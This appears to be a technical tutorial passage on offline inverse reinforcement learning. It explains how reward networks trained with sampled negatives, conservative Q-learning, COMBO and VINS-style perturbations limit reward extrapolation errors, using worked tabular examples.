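# Training reward networks with sampled negatives in offline inverse reinforcement learning

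## Inferring a reward from fixed demonstrations, and what goes wrong outside them

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what an agent is trying to achieve by searching for a reward function that would explain its recorded behaviour. The agent is usually an expert. A reward function is a rule that scores every action in every situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts with one and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse approach is useful when a task is easier to demonstrate than to score. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions walking and driving as examples. Economists have worked on much the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two fields' standard models coincide under matching assumptions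 about randomness in the agent's choices.

In offline inverse reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed dataset of demonstrations. It cannot try an action to see what happens or ask the expert for more demonstrations. Healthcare and autonomous driving are natural applications, since trial and error there is dangerous and records of human decisions already exist. The learned reward then usually goes to a planner, an algorithm that searches for behaviour with a high reward. Demonstrations cover few of the possible states, but a reward network assigns a reward to every state, so a planner that maximises this reward will tend to find the states where it is too high.

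One remedy is to sample *negatives*, which are states or actions absent from the demonstrations, and train the network to give them low rewards. Training also raises the reward on *positives*, which are the demonstrated states or state-action pairs.

### States, policies and visits

The usual model of step-by-step action is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ (the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$), a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

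A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$, whose return is the discounted sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return of $\pi$ starting from state $s$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

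The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. If $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, the measure is

$$\rho^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big(P_0(s,a)+\gamma P_1(s,a)+\gamma^2P_2(s,a)+\cdots\big).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to one, so the expected return of $\pi$ is the average reward under $\rho^\pi$ times the constant $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) restates the result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so we can work with visits instead of policies without losing information.

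### The maximum-entropy objective

Write $r$ for the learned reward, $\rho^E$ for the expert's occupancy measure and $\mathbb{E}_\rho$ for an average over pairs drawn from $\rho$. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, state maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as the min-max problem

$$\min_{r}\;\Big(\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho^\pi}[r(s,a)]+\alpha H(\pi)\Big)-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^E}[r(s,a)]+\psi(r).$$

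The first average of $r$ is what the best policy earns under the candidate reward, and the second is what the expert earns. Without the other two terms, the expression is the margin by which the best policy outscores the expert. A good reward makes this margin small, but it cannot fall below zero, because the best policy is chosen from a set that includes the expert's.

On its own that criterion is too weak, because a reward of zero everywhere gives a margin of zero and so is consistent with any behaviour. The entropy term $\alpha H(\pi)$ fixes this. $H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho^\pi}[-\log\pi(a\mid s)]$ measures how random the policy's choices are, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on that randomness. Under a zero reward the best policy now picks actions uniformly at random, which does not match expert behaviour. The entropy term also gives every action some probability, so the model can treat an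 expert's occasional mistake as noise. The resulting policy chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $Q$ now includes future entropy bonuses as well as rewards.

The last term, $\psi(r)$, is a convex penalty on the reward, for instance on its square. Ho and Ermon added it because a flexible reward function easily overfits a finite dataset. They also proved that solving the whole problem amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, where $\psi$ determines how closeness is measured.

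Now consider how the reward changes during training. If the reward is a table with one entry per state-action pair, and the regulariser is set aside, a gradient step of size $\eta$ is

$$r(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r(s,a)+\eta\,\big(\rho^E(s,a)-\rho^\pi(s,a)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the best policy under the current reward. Gleave and Toyer derive the general version, in which the same difference of visits acts on the parameters of the reward function. The expert's visits push the reward up and the policy's own visits push it down. So the standard method already has negatives, namely whatever the current policy visits. Kang even uses the term for adversarial variants, in which a classifier learns to tell the expert's transitions from the policy's.

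This makes the procedure self-correcting, so nobody has to guess in advance where the errors are. If a state's score is too high, the policy visits that state, the visits show up in $\rho^\pi$, and training lowers the score until visiting the state no longer increases the policy's return.

### What the offline setting takes away

The correction depends on $\rho^\pi$, which depends on the real transition function. The usual way to estimate $\rho^\pi$ is to run the current policy in the environment after every change to the reward, but the offline setting doesn't allow this. The dataset still supplies the expert's average, but there is no longer a source of samples for the term that pushed the reward down.

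Dropping the term does not work, because a network that outputs a huge number for every input would then fit the demonstrations perfectly. Reweighting recorded trajectories to resemble the policy's own is possible in theory, but Kang points out that the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the horizon, and no weighting can produce a state that the recordings lack. A third option is to fit a dynamics model, which predicts the next state, and run the policy inside it. Yue and colleagues note that a naive version of this often performs poorly in high-dimensional, continuous environments. The model is learned from the same limited data as the reward, and Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* that errors in the model can compound errors in the reward.

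The severity of these problems depends on which recordings are available. *Expert data* are demonstrations by the expert. *Diverse data* are recordings of mixed or poor behaviour, which are often cheaper and more plentiful. The support of the data distribution is the set of states and actions it can produce, and everything else is off-support. Diverse data enlarge the support and show which states follow actions that the expert never takes, but they have no labels marking which of those actions were mistakes.

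*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) examines which rewards are certain to make a deterministic expert optimal, whatever the unrecorded actions might do. With expert data alone, every such reward must score the expert's action at least as high as any alternative in the same state. These rewards therefore cannot explain an expert who gives up an immediate gain for a later one, and the method comes close to behavioural cloning, which copies actions state by state. The restriction on an alternative action disappears once the data show that it leads somewhere different.

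The opposite mistake is to treat everything unrecorded as bad. Ho and Ermon observe that in a large environment, a finite sample leaves the expert's estimated occupancy measure at exactly zero for most state-action pairs. Matching it exactly would keep the learned policy away from those pairs just because they weren't recorded.

### Ambiguity, harmless and otherwise

*Reward ambiguity* is the fact that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described it as a key issue. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), that paper was the first to formally introduce the inverse reinforcement learning problem. More data does not remove the ambiguity, because the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour,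 as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) stresses.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless to a planner. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')].$$

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs on average and leave only $\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can affect, so the best policy stays the same. Kang also states the converse, that two rewards that produce the same maximum-entropy policy in every state can differ only in this way. The difference may still matter to someone who wants to know the expert's actual preferences, but it doesn't affect whether a policy works in the same environment.

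The condition "in every state" does not hold offline. Gleave and Toyer point out that many rewards consistent with a set of demonstrations lead to different optimal policies, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reach. Lazzati and colleagues make this precise with the feasible set, the set of all rewards under which the expert earns the highest possible return. Computing this set requires knowing where every action leads, and they prove that no amount of offline data is enough to learn it under partial coverage.

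*Reward extrapolation error* is the error of a learned reward on states and actions outside its training data. It differs from ambiguity, which is a property of the inference problem: the data do not determine the reward outside their support, and extrapolation error depends on the values a particular network assigns there. A reward table would keep its initial values for those states and actions. In a network, states share weights, so raising the reward of a demonstrated state also changes the rewards of states that the network represents similarly, in a direction and by an amount that nobody chose.

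### Five states

A small example shows how this misleads a planner. Five states lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts in state 1 and can move left, move right or stay, and the reward depends only on the state it is in. The discount factor is 0.9. The expert walks from 1 to 2 to 3 and then stays there, so the demonstrations contain only states 1, 2 and 3. Table A below is the true reward. Table B differs only in state 5, which does not appear in the demonstrations.

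| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in table A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward in table B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Expert's occupancy | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.810 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner's occupancy under table B | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.656 |

The two tables fit the demonstrations equally well, since both give them a return of 8.1. We also can't tell from the recordings that table B is a bad explanation of the expert, because the expert never moves right from state 3 in them. If a wall blocked that move, stopping in state 3 would be optimal under either table.

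There is no wall, and we assume a planner whose model reflects this. We also ignore the entropy bonus. Under both tables, staying in state 3 forever is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$. Under table B, continuing to state 5 and staying there is worth $1+0+0.81\times 2/(1-0.9)=17.2$. So the planner follows the demonstrated path for two steps, then continues past its end to state 5. Its predicted return from the start is 13.9, but its return under the true reward is 0.81, a tenth of the expert's.

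With access to the real environment, one maximum-entropy update would fix this. State 5 receives 66% of the planner's discounted visits and none of the expert's, so a gradient step of size 1 lowers its reward from 2 to 1.34. The same step raises the reward of state 3, which the planner visits less often than the expert does, from 1 to 1.73. Staying in state 3 is then worth 17.3, compared with 12.5 for walking on, so the planner stays. Offline, with only expert data, there are no recorded visits to state 5 to subtract, so its reward stays at 2.

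A sampled negative substitutes for the missing visits. Any method that uses sampled negatives involves three choices, and the chain illustrates each one.

The first is where the negatives come from. To keep the planner in state 3, a negative at state 5 only has to lower the reward there below about 1.11, while a negative at state 4 alone, one step from the data, would have to lower the reward there below −8. Methods get negatives by perturbing recorded states and actions, running a policy in a learned dynamics model (as CLARE does), searching for inputs that the current reward scores too highly, or drawing on diverse data.

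The second is how hard to push the reward down. If the push is too weak, the planner still walks to state 5. A push that is too strong does no harm here, but only because state 5 really is worthless. If state 5 were a better goal that the expert never found, the same push would hide it, and the recordings would look identical in both cases. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers value estimates on sampled actions, requires a similar weight.

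The third keeps the reward high on the data. In the chain, the planner leaves whenever the reward in state 5 exceeds that in state 3 by more than a ninth. If the two states share weights and a negative sample halves both rewards, their ratio is still two to one, so the planner still leaves. The loss therefore has to raise the reward on the positives as well as lower it on the negatives, and it has to set the balance between the two.

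## The loss that lowers reward on sampled negatives, and its likeness to conservative Q-learning

Write $p$ for the distribution of state-action pairs in the demonstrations and $q$ for the distribution that supplies the negatives. The loss for the reward network is the mean reward on the negatives, minus the mean reward on the data, plus a regulariser:

$$L(r)=\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[r(s,a)]+\psi(r).$$

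Training minimizes $L$, so the first term lowers the reward on the negatives and the second raises it on the demonstrations. Here $q$ replaces the policy's own visits $\rho^\pi$, which the learner can't measure offline.

### Four state-action pairs

When there are few enough pairs to list in a table, we can solve for the reward exactly. Take the regulariser $\psi(r)=\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum r(s,a)^2$. The derivative of the loss with respect to one entry is $q-p+\lambda r$, and setting it to zero gives

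$$r(s,a)=\frac{p(s,a)-q(s,a)}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose there are four pairs, with data frequencies $p=(0.6,\,0.4,\,0,\,0)$, negative frequencies $q=(0.3,\,0.2,\,0.5,\,0)$ and $\lambda=1$. The learned reward is $(0.3,\,0.2,\,-0.5,\,0)$. Half of the negatives are pairs that the expert uses, the first two, but both still get a positive reward because they are more common in the data than among the negatives.

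Without the second term, the solution would be $-q/\lambda$, or $(-0.3,\,-0.2,\,-0.5,\,0)$. Every sampled pair would have a negative reward, and a planner would prefer the fourth pair, which appears in neither sample. The second term keeps the rewards from all falling. Since $p$ and $q$ each sum to one, the rewards in the full solution sum to zero, so some can be negative only if others are positive.

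The regulariser is needed because the first two terms are linear in the reward. In this example they come to −0.38, and doubling every reward gives −0.76. Unless $p=q$, scaling up the rewards in this way would make the loss decrease without bound. A squared penalty eventually grows faster than the linear terms fall, so the loss has a minimum.

In the table, $\lambda$ sets only the scale of the rewards, not the degree of caution. Halving it doubles every reward, which doesn't change the behavior of a planner that ignores the entropy bonus. To change the balance, we need a separate weight $w$ on the first term, which gives $r=(p-wq)/\lambda$. At $w=2$ the example becomes $(0,\,0,\,-1,\,0)$, so the demonstrated pairs tie with the unknown pair, and any higher weight puts them below it. The weighted loss of Yue and colleagues scales the negative term so that the total weights on the two sides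 stay equal.

The fourth pair's reward stays at 0 because neither sample contains that pair. Whether 0 is low enough depends on the other rewards. If the sampler had produced $q=(0.1,\,0.5,\,0.4,\,0)$ instead, the reward would be $(0.5,\,-0.1,\,-0.4,\,0)$, and the second pair, which makes up 40% of the expert's data, would score below the unseen fourth pair. The second pair would then be a false negative, a good pair wrongly sampled as a negative. A demonstrated pair's reward is negative whenever the pair is more frequent among the negatives than in the data.

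### Which pairs the regulariser reaches

Summing a penalty over every pair is infeasible in a large or continuous space, so training has to average it over some distribution $m$ that can be sampled. The solution then becomes $r=(p-q)/(\lambda m)$, which changes the result substantially. The table below keeps the first example's $p$ and $q$ and changes only the regulariser.

| Regulariser ($\lambda=1$) | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
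|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square summed over all four pairs | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Square averaged over the data | 0.5 | 0.5 | no lower limit | undetermined |
| Square averaged over half data, half negatives | 0.67 | 0.67 | −2 | undetermined |
| No square, rewards limited to between −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | undetermined |

If the penalty covers only the data, it doesn't limit the third pair's reward, which keeps falling for as long as training continues. Including the negatives in the average prevents this. The fourth pair's reward is 0 only in the first row, where the regulariser applies to it directly. In the other rows, a network would give it whatever reward its shared weights happened to produce, which need not be 0.

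The choice of regulariser also determines what the learned policy matches. According to Yue and colleagues, a squared regulariser corresponds to a chi-squared distance between occupancy measures, and a hard limit on the reward corresponds to total variation distance.

### Conservative Q-learning

Offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem with Q-values, even though its datasets do record rewards. The usual method fits $Q(s,a)$ to a Bellman target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

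$$y(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')].$$

The next action $a'$ comes from the learned policy, which may choose actions that are not in the dataset. The Q-values of these actions are guesses. The policy favors actions whose Q-values are too high, and the targets then propagate the error to earlier states.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to this fitting step. Let $D$ be the dataset, $\pi_D(a\mid s)$ the frequency of each action in a recorded state, and $q(a\mid s)$ the distribution of negative actions. Each round of conservative Q-learning (CQL) minimises

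$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim q}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\big].$$

The bracket has the same form as the first two terms of the reward loss, with Q-values in place of rewards. The squared term takes over the regulariser's job, but it pulls each value towards its target instead of towards zero. The table solution is

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\beta\left(\frac{q(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

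If the data for a state contain one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the negatives are drawn evenly from the two, then with $\beta=1$ the penalty raises the common action's value by 0.375 and lowers the rare action's value by 1.5. So CQL doesn't underestimate every action, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points out. But for a policy that picks evenly between the two actions, the penalty lowers the average value by 0.5625. When $q=\pi$, the average reduction is $\sum_a(\pi-\pi_D)^2/\pi_D$, which is never negative.

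That fact is the core of the method's guarantee. Kumar and colleagues prove that the learned value of a policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value in every recorded state. An earlier version of their loss, without the term that raises values on the data, bounds every action separately, but the bound is looser. The guarantee for the full loss needs several conditions:

- The negatives have to come from the policy under evaluation, so $q=\pi$.
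- The proof assumes that every action has some probability in each recorded state. For an action with $\pi_D=0$, the formula divides by zero, just as the second row of the table above gives no lower limit for the third pair. This is awkward, because absent actions are the ones the penalty is meant for.
- The weight $\beta$ has to outweigh sampling error. The necessary weight shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to a state. It also grows without limit as $\pi$ approaches $\pi_D$, since the penalty then vanishes and leaves no margin.
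- The second term has to raise values under the data's own action frequencies. For any other choice, there is some policy whose value the method can overestimate.
- When the policy and the Q-function train together, the policy has to change slowly. Kumar and colleagues accordingly gave the policy a learning rate of 0.00003, at most about a third of the Q-function's.

The theorems cover tables, linear functions and a simplified model of neural networks. Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis for deep networks to future work.

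The fourth condition matters when extending the guarantee to demonstrations. Suppose a dataset mixes expert and other recordings so that two actions are equally common, and the expert always takes the first. If the loss raises values only on the expert's action, the penalty becomes $\beta(q-\pi_E)/\pi_D$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. For a policy that takes the first action 75% of the time, the average penalty is $-0.25\beta$, so the method overestimates that policy's value. A reward loss with expert positives and a mixed dataset has the same imbalance.

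#### The log-sum-exp form

In practice CQL usually doesn't fix $q$ in advance. It looks for the negatives that would hurt most, by choosing $q$ to maximise the average Q-value plus the entropy of $q$. The solution is $q(a\mid s)\propto\exp Q(s,a)$, and the penalty becomes

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_D}[Q(s,a)]\Big].$$

The log-sum-exp is a soft version of the maximum. Minimizing it lowers each action's value in proportion to that action's share of the total $\exp Q$, so it mainly affects the actions with the highest current values and has little effect on those whose values are already low. The values of actions absent from the data can keep falling, but more and more slowly.

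This form also links CQL to inverse reinforcement learning. In a one-step task, the Q-value is the reward, and the expression in brackets is the maximum-entropy objective with an entropy weight of one and no regulariser. It is also the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions under a policy proportional to $\exp Q$. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) uses this likelihood to motivate a method for learning rewards.

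#### How well it works

Kumar and colleagues checked the bound on three datasets for a simulated one-legged hopper by comparing predicted values with returns in the simulator. CQL's predictions were 7 to 43 points too low, and those of the version without the second term were 23 to 157 points too low. Taking the minimum over an ensemble of Q-functions, a standard guard against overestimation, gave values that were too high by thousands at best and trillions at worst.

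Another test compared the values assigned to recorded actions with the highest value in a random sample of actions. On data from a near-deterministic expert, a method that only constrained the policy came to assign higher values to the random actions than to the expert's, and the gap grew during training until performance collapsed. On more varied data the gap was smaller. CQL generally assigned higher values to the recorded actions on both datasets. This is probably the most relevant result for offline inverse reinforcement learning, where the demonstrations are usually narrow, and it suggests that constraining the policy doesn't by itself correct a bad score.

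The gains in final performance came mostly from mixed data. On the hopper's expert-only dataset, CQL scored 109.9 and behavioural cloning 109.0, on a scale where 100 is about expert level. On a mixture of expert and random recordings, CQL scored 110.5 and cloning 10.1. However, CQL could use the recorded rewards to identify the good half of the mixture.

The penalty weight still needs some tuning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common range of 1 to 10, or the weight can be adjusted automatically to keep the gap between sampled and recorded actions near a target. Too large a weight makes the values too pessimistic to be useful. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report less of this over-pessimism when the Bellman target spans several recorded steps. *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for moving from offline to online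 training, still uses CQL as its backbone.

### COMBO: negatives from a learned model

CQL's negatives are new actions in recorded states. A reward network also needs negatives with new states, since a planner may reach states that the recordings lack. Its loss is therefore closer to that of *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), an extension of CQL that lowers values on state-action pairs in which the state may be new too.

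COMBO first fits a dynamics model, which here also predicts the reward. It then runs the current policy inside the model, starting from recorded states, and uses the resulting pairs as negatives. The loss lowers the Q-function on these rollouts and raises it on the recorded pairs. It also fits Bellman targets on a mixture $m$, with a fraction $f$ of real data and the rest from the model. With $p$ and $q$ now denoting frequencies of recorded and rolled-out pairs, the table solution is

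$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\beta\,\frac{q(s,a)-p(s,a)}{m(s,a)}.$$

Apart from the target $y$, this is the reward solution $(p-q)/(\lambda m)$ with $\beta$ in place of $1/\lambda$. At $f=\tfrac12$ it matches the third row of the table of regularisers, and CQL's solution matches the second row within each recorded state.

Putting rollouts into the mixture also removes the division by zero. If the model's share of the mixture comes from the current policy, a pair that only the model reaches has $p=0$ and $m=(1-f)q$. Its penalty is then $\beta/(1-f)$, however often the rollouts visit it, but with the plain sum of squares, the reward of a rarely sampled negative hardly changes.

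The guarantee is weaker than CQL's in one respect. For a large enough $\beta$, the learned value averaged over starting states is a lower bound on the true average, but the values of individual recorded states may be too high. Yu and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes the method less pessimistic where it has data.

The experiments support that view when the task differs from the recorded behaviour. In one, the recordings show a simulated two-legged runner learning to run fast, and the new task is to jump as high as possible. COMBO's average return was 5,309, compared with 741 for CQL and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. In another, the recordings show a robot arm trained to open a door, and the new task is to close it. COMBO succeeded 98.3% of the time and CQL 36.7%.

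To build these tasks, Yu and colleagues recomputed the reward of every recorded step for the new goal. They could do this because they knew the reward function, whereas in offline inverse reinforcement learning the learner is trying to find it.

### No observed rewards to hold the level

In CQL and COMBO, the penalty corrects an estimate that is also fitted to a Bellman target containing observed rewards, so the solution is the target minus a penalty. The reward loss has no such target, and its tabular solution consists only of the difference between positives and negatives.

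As the dataset grows, CQL needs a smaller $\beta$ to keep its bound, so the negatives can have less influence and the recorded rewards more. In reward learning, more demonstrations make $p$ more accurate, but the learned reward is still $(p-q)/\lambda$, so two people with unlimited demonstrations and different samplers would still learn different rewards.

"Conservative" also has a weaker meaning for rewards than for Q-values. A policy has a definite value under a known reward, and an estimate can be below that value. But because of reward ambiguity, there is no single true reward for the learned one to be below. We can only ask that unfamiliar state-action pairs rank low enough, relative to demonstrated ones, that a planner gains nothing by leaving the data for them.

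COMBO's tuning rule also fails when applied to the reward loss. Yu and colleagues wanted to choose COMBO's settings without online trials, so they tried a small set and kept the one with the lowest mean value on rollouts relative to data. In the four-pair example, the gap is $-0.38/\lambda$, so this rule would always choose the smallest $\lambda$, even though $\lambda$ changes only the scale of the reward.

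### Constants and the end of an episode

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward leaves the first two terms of the loss, $\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\mathbb{E}_p[r]$, unchanged, so only the regulariser determines the overall reward level. In a task that never ends, this level doesn't affect how policies rank, because adding $c$ changes every policy's return by the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$. If episodes can end after $T$ steps, the change is $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, which is larger in magnitude for policies with longer episodes.

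*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how easily this goes wrong. There are two ordinary states and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A worse policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal.

With the expert's steps as positives, the worse policy's steps as negatives, and $\lambda=1$, the table solution gives the step from 1 to 2 a reward of 0, because that step makes up half of both samples. The final step gets 0.25, because it makes up half of the positives and a quarter of the negatives. The step back gets −0.25. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.2475 and the detour earns about −0.005. Adding 0.2 to every reward leaves the first two terms of the loss unchanged, but the expert's route then earns 0.65 and the detour 0.78.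 Adding any constant above about 0.13 makes the detour earn more than the expert's route.

Kostrikov and colleagues studied the problem in adversarial imitation, where the reward comes from a classifier that learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's. One common formula for that reward is never negative, so agents learn to loop near the expert's path instead of finishing the episode. Another is never positive, so agents learn to end the episode early.

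*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these survival bias and termination bias, and argues that rewards that can take either sign avoid both. Kostrikov and colleagues had already described a counterexample, in which the classifier easily distinguishes an untrained policy from the expert, so most early rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early. Allowing both signs seems necessary, but it doesn't set the reward's overall level correctly.

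Their remedy is to treat the end of an episode as a state that continues forever and to learn its reward instead of leaving it at zero. This should also work with sampled negatives, as long as both the positives and the negatives include these end states. CQL doesn't need it, because the recorded rewards already determine the value of ending an episode.

### One step's reward and long-run value

A Q-value summarises all the reward that follows an action, while a reward covers a single step. In the chain of five states with the wrong reward in state 5, moving right from state 3 has a Q-value of 17.2 and staying has a Q-value of 10. Lowering the Q-value of moving right by just over 7.2 keeps the planner in state 3, regardless of the rewards in later states.

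A lower reward only matters when the agent collects it, so a small cut was enough in state 5, where the planner would settle, while state 4, which it crosses once, needed a cut of more than 8. If the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the cut needed in state 5 is still about 1, but the one in state 4 grows to 98. A network whose demonstrated rewards are around 1 is unlikely to produce a penalty of that size. Negatives close to the data therefore can't be relied on to keep a planner away from a large error further out, and the sampler has to reach the places where a planner would stay.

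The two kinds of penalty are not as far apart as this makes them look. CQL applies its penalty in every round of fitting, and the effect accumulates along the trajectory. For a fixed policy in the table case, the final Q-values are exactly what ordinary evaluation would give under the altered reward

$$r(s,a)-\beta\left(\frac{q(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

CQL can be read as lowering the reward of unusual actions and then planning as normal. The expression for this lowered reward starts with the observed $r(s,a)$, which a learned reward lacks.

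### The penalty in reward learning from ratings

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, write the same penalty for a reward network explicitly. They train the network on people's ratings of whole trajectories so that its predicted returns rank the trajectories in the same order as the ratings. In an appendix, they suggest adding a penalty equal to the mean reward on out-of-distribution pairs minus the mean reward on the dataset. They cite CQL as a reason to expect this to help when the data leave the reward underspecified.

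The experiments used a small squared penalty on the rewards instead of this penalty, so the method's good results on simulated robots are not evidence for or against sampled negatives. The penalty would also need to do less if the data included ratings, because ratings rank bad trajectories below good ones. It would then adjust a reward that already had another source of information, as it does in CQL. Expert demonstrations alone provide no such ranking to adjust.

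## Negatives made by perturbing demonstrated states and actions

The simplest way to get negatives is to perturb the demonstrations, which requires no second dataset. Adding a little random noise to a recorded state usually produces a state the expert never visited. *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling* (Luo, Xu and Ma, 2019) introduced Value Iteration with Negative Sampling (VINS), an algorithm based on this idea.

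VINS lowers a value function rather than a reward. The reward is known from the start and is −1 for every step until a robot reaches its goal. The value of a demonstrated state is therefore the negative of the number of steps the expert still needed, and the remaining problem is what value to give the states around it.

### How VINS works

Each round of training draws a batch of recorded transitions and first fits the value function to them, pulling $V(s)$ towards $-1+V(s')$. It then adds Gaussian noise to each recorded state $s$ to get a perturbed state $\tilde s$, and reduces

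$$\big(V(s)-\lambda\lVert s-\tilde s\rVert-V(\tilde s)\big)^2.$$

A slowly updated copy of the network supplies $V(s)$, so this term acts on the perturbed state. Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which value falls with distance from the recorded state, not the regulariser weight of the previous section. If the recorded state has value −5, $\lambda$ is 2 and the noise moves the state by 0.1, the target is $-5-2\times0.1=-5.2$.

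The same batch also trains a dynamics model. VINS starts with the action given by behavioural cloning, generates random variations on it, and uses the model to predict the state that would follow each one, only one step ahead. It then executes the variation whose predicted state has the highest value. Values rise toward the expert's path, so when the robot drifts off it, the search tends to choose an action that leads back.

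The penalty depends on how far a perturbed state is from a recorded one, whereas the plain reward loss penalizes every negative equally. A perturbed state very close to a recorded one gets almost the same target as the recorded one, so near-duplicates do little harm.

Luo and colleagues argue that a nearby unseen state should be worth less than the recorded one, because otherwise the expert would probably have gone there. This is doubtful as a claim about true values, since the expert doesn't choose where it starts, and a state slightly closer to the goal is worth more whether or not anyone recorded it. But VINS can work with inaccurate values as long as they decrease with distance from the demonstrated states, so that the policy returns to those states.

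### The same recipe applied to a reward

In the five-state chain, the expert settles in state 3, which is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. A VINS-style negative at state 4 has the target $10-\lambda$. From state 3, staying scores 10 and moving right scores $10-\lambda$, so the policy stays for any positive $\lambda$, and the error in state 5 doesn't affect its behavior.

If we apply the recipe to the reward instead, the target at state 4 is $1-\lambda$. The planner stays in state 3 only if the reward at state 4 is below −8, so $\lambda$ must exceed 9. Small noise therefore protects a reward much less than it protects a value.

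A reward network also lacks the known reward of −1 per step that VINS uses to fix its values on the demonstrations. The target for a perturbed state is set relative to the network's own output at the recorded state, so another part of the loss has to keep that output high.

Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, use the recipe this way in offline inverse reinforcement learning. Their network learns a successor representation, a vector that predicts which features the expert will encounter later, with later ones discounted. The reward is the length of this vector, so it is high where the expert often goes. They add noise to both the state and the action, and multiply the reward instead of subtracting from it:

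$$r(\tilde s,\tilde a)\;\to\; r(s,a)\,\exp(-d/\sigma^2),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two pairs, measured on the action and learned features of the state, and $\sigma$ controls how fast the reward decays. With a recorded reward of 1, $\sigma=0.3$ and $d=0.1$, the target is 0.33. It levels off at zero further out, while a linear penalty keeps growing. Multiplication is only safe because the length of a vector is never negative. Multiplying VINS's value of −5 by 0.9 would give −4.5 and make straying look attractive.

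Azad and colleagues corrupted expert trajectories with increasing noise and added up the learned rewards. The totals for corrupted and clean trajectories were similar without negatives, but when negatives were used, the total dropped at the smallest noise level and then fell steeply as the noise increased. This is direct evidence that negatives reduce reward extrapolation error, though only for the kind of deviation the network had trained on.

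Azad and colleagues also compared policies on three robot manipulation tasks. Using negatives improved performance or left it similar on each task, and the exponential decay did better than VINS's linear one, especially at stacking cubes. On that task their full method scored 71.0 and behavioural cloning scored 51.4, but the method's standard deviation over five seeds was 18.4. They also chose each run's best checkpoint by testing it in the simulator every 10,000 steps, which a strictly offline learner can't do.

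### Why noise leaves the demonstrations

The geometric argument for VINS assumes that the expert's states form a thin set in a much larger space, like a curve in a room. Gaussian noise spreads in every direction, so a perturbed state has zero probability of landing exactly on the curve. Most random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular to the curve, so the original state is close to the demonstrated state nearest the perturbed one, and the length of the noise approximates the perturbed state's distance to the whole set. This avoids searching the data for the true nearest neighbour.

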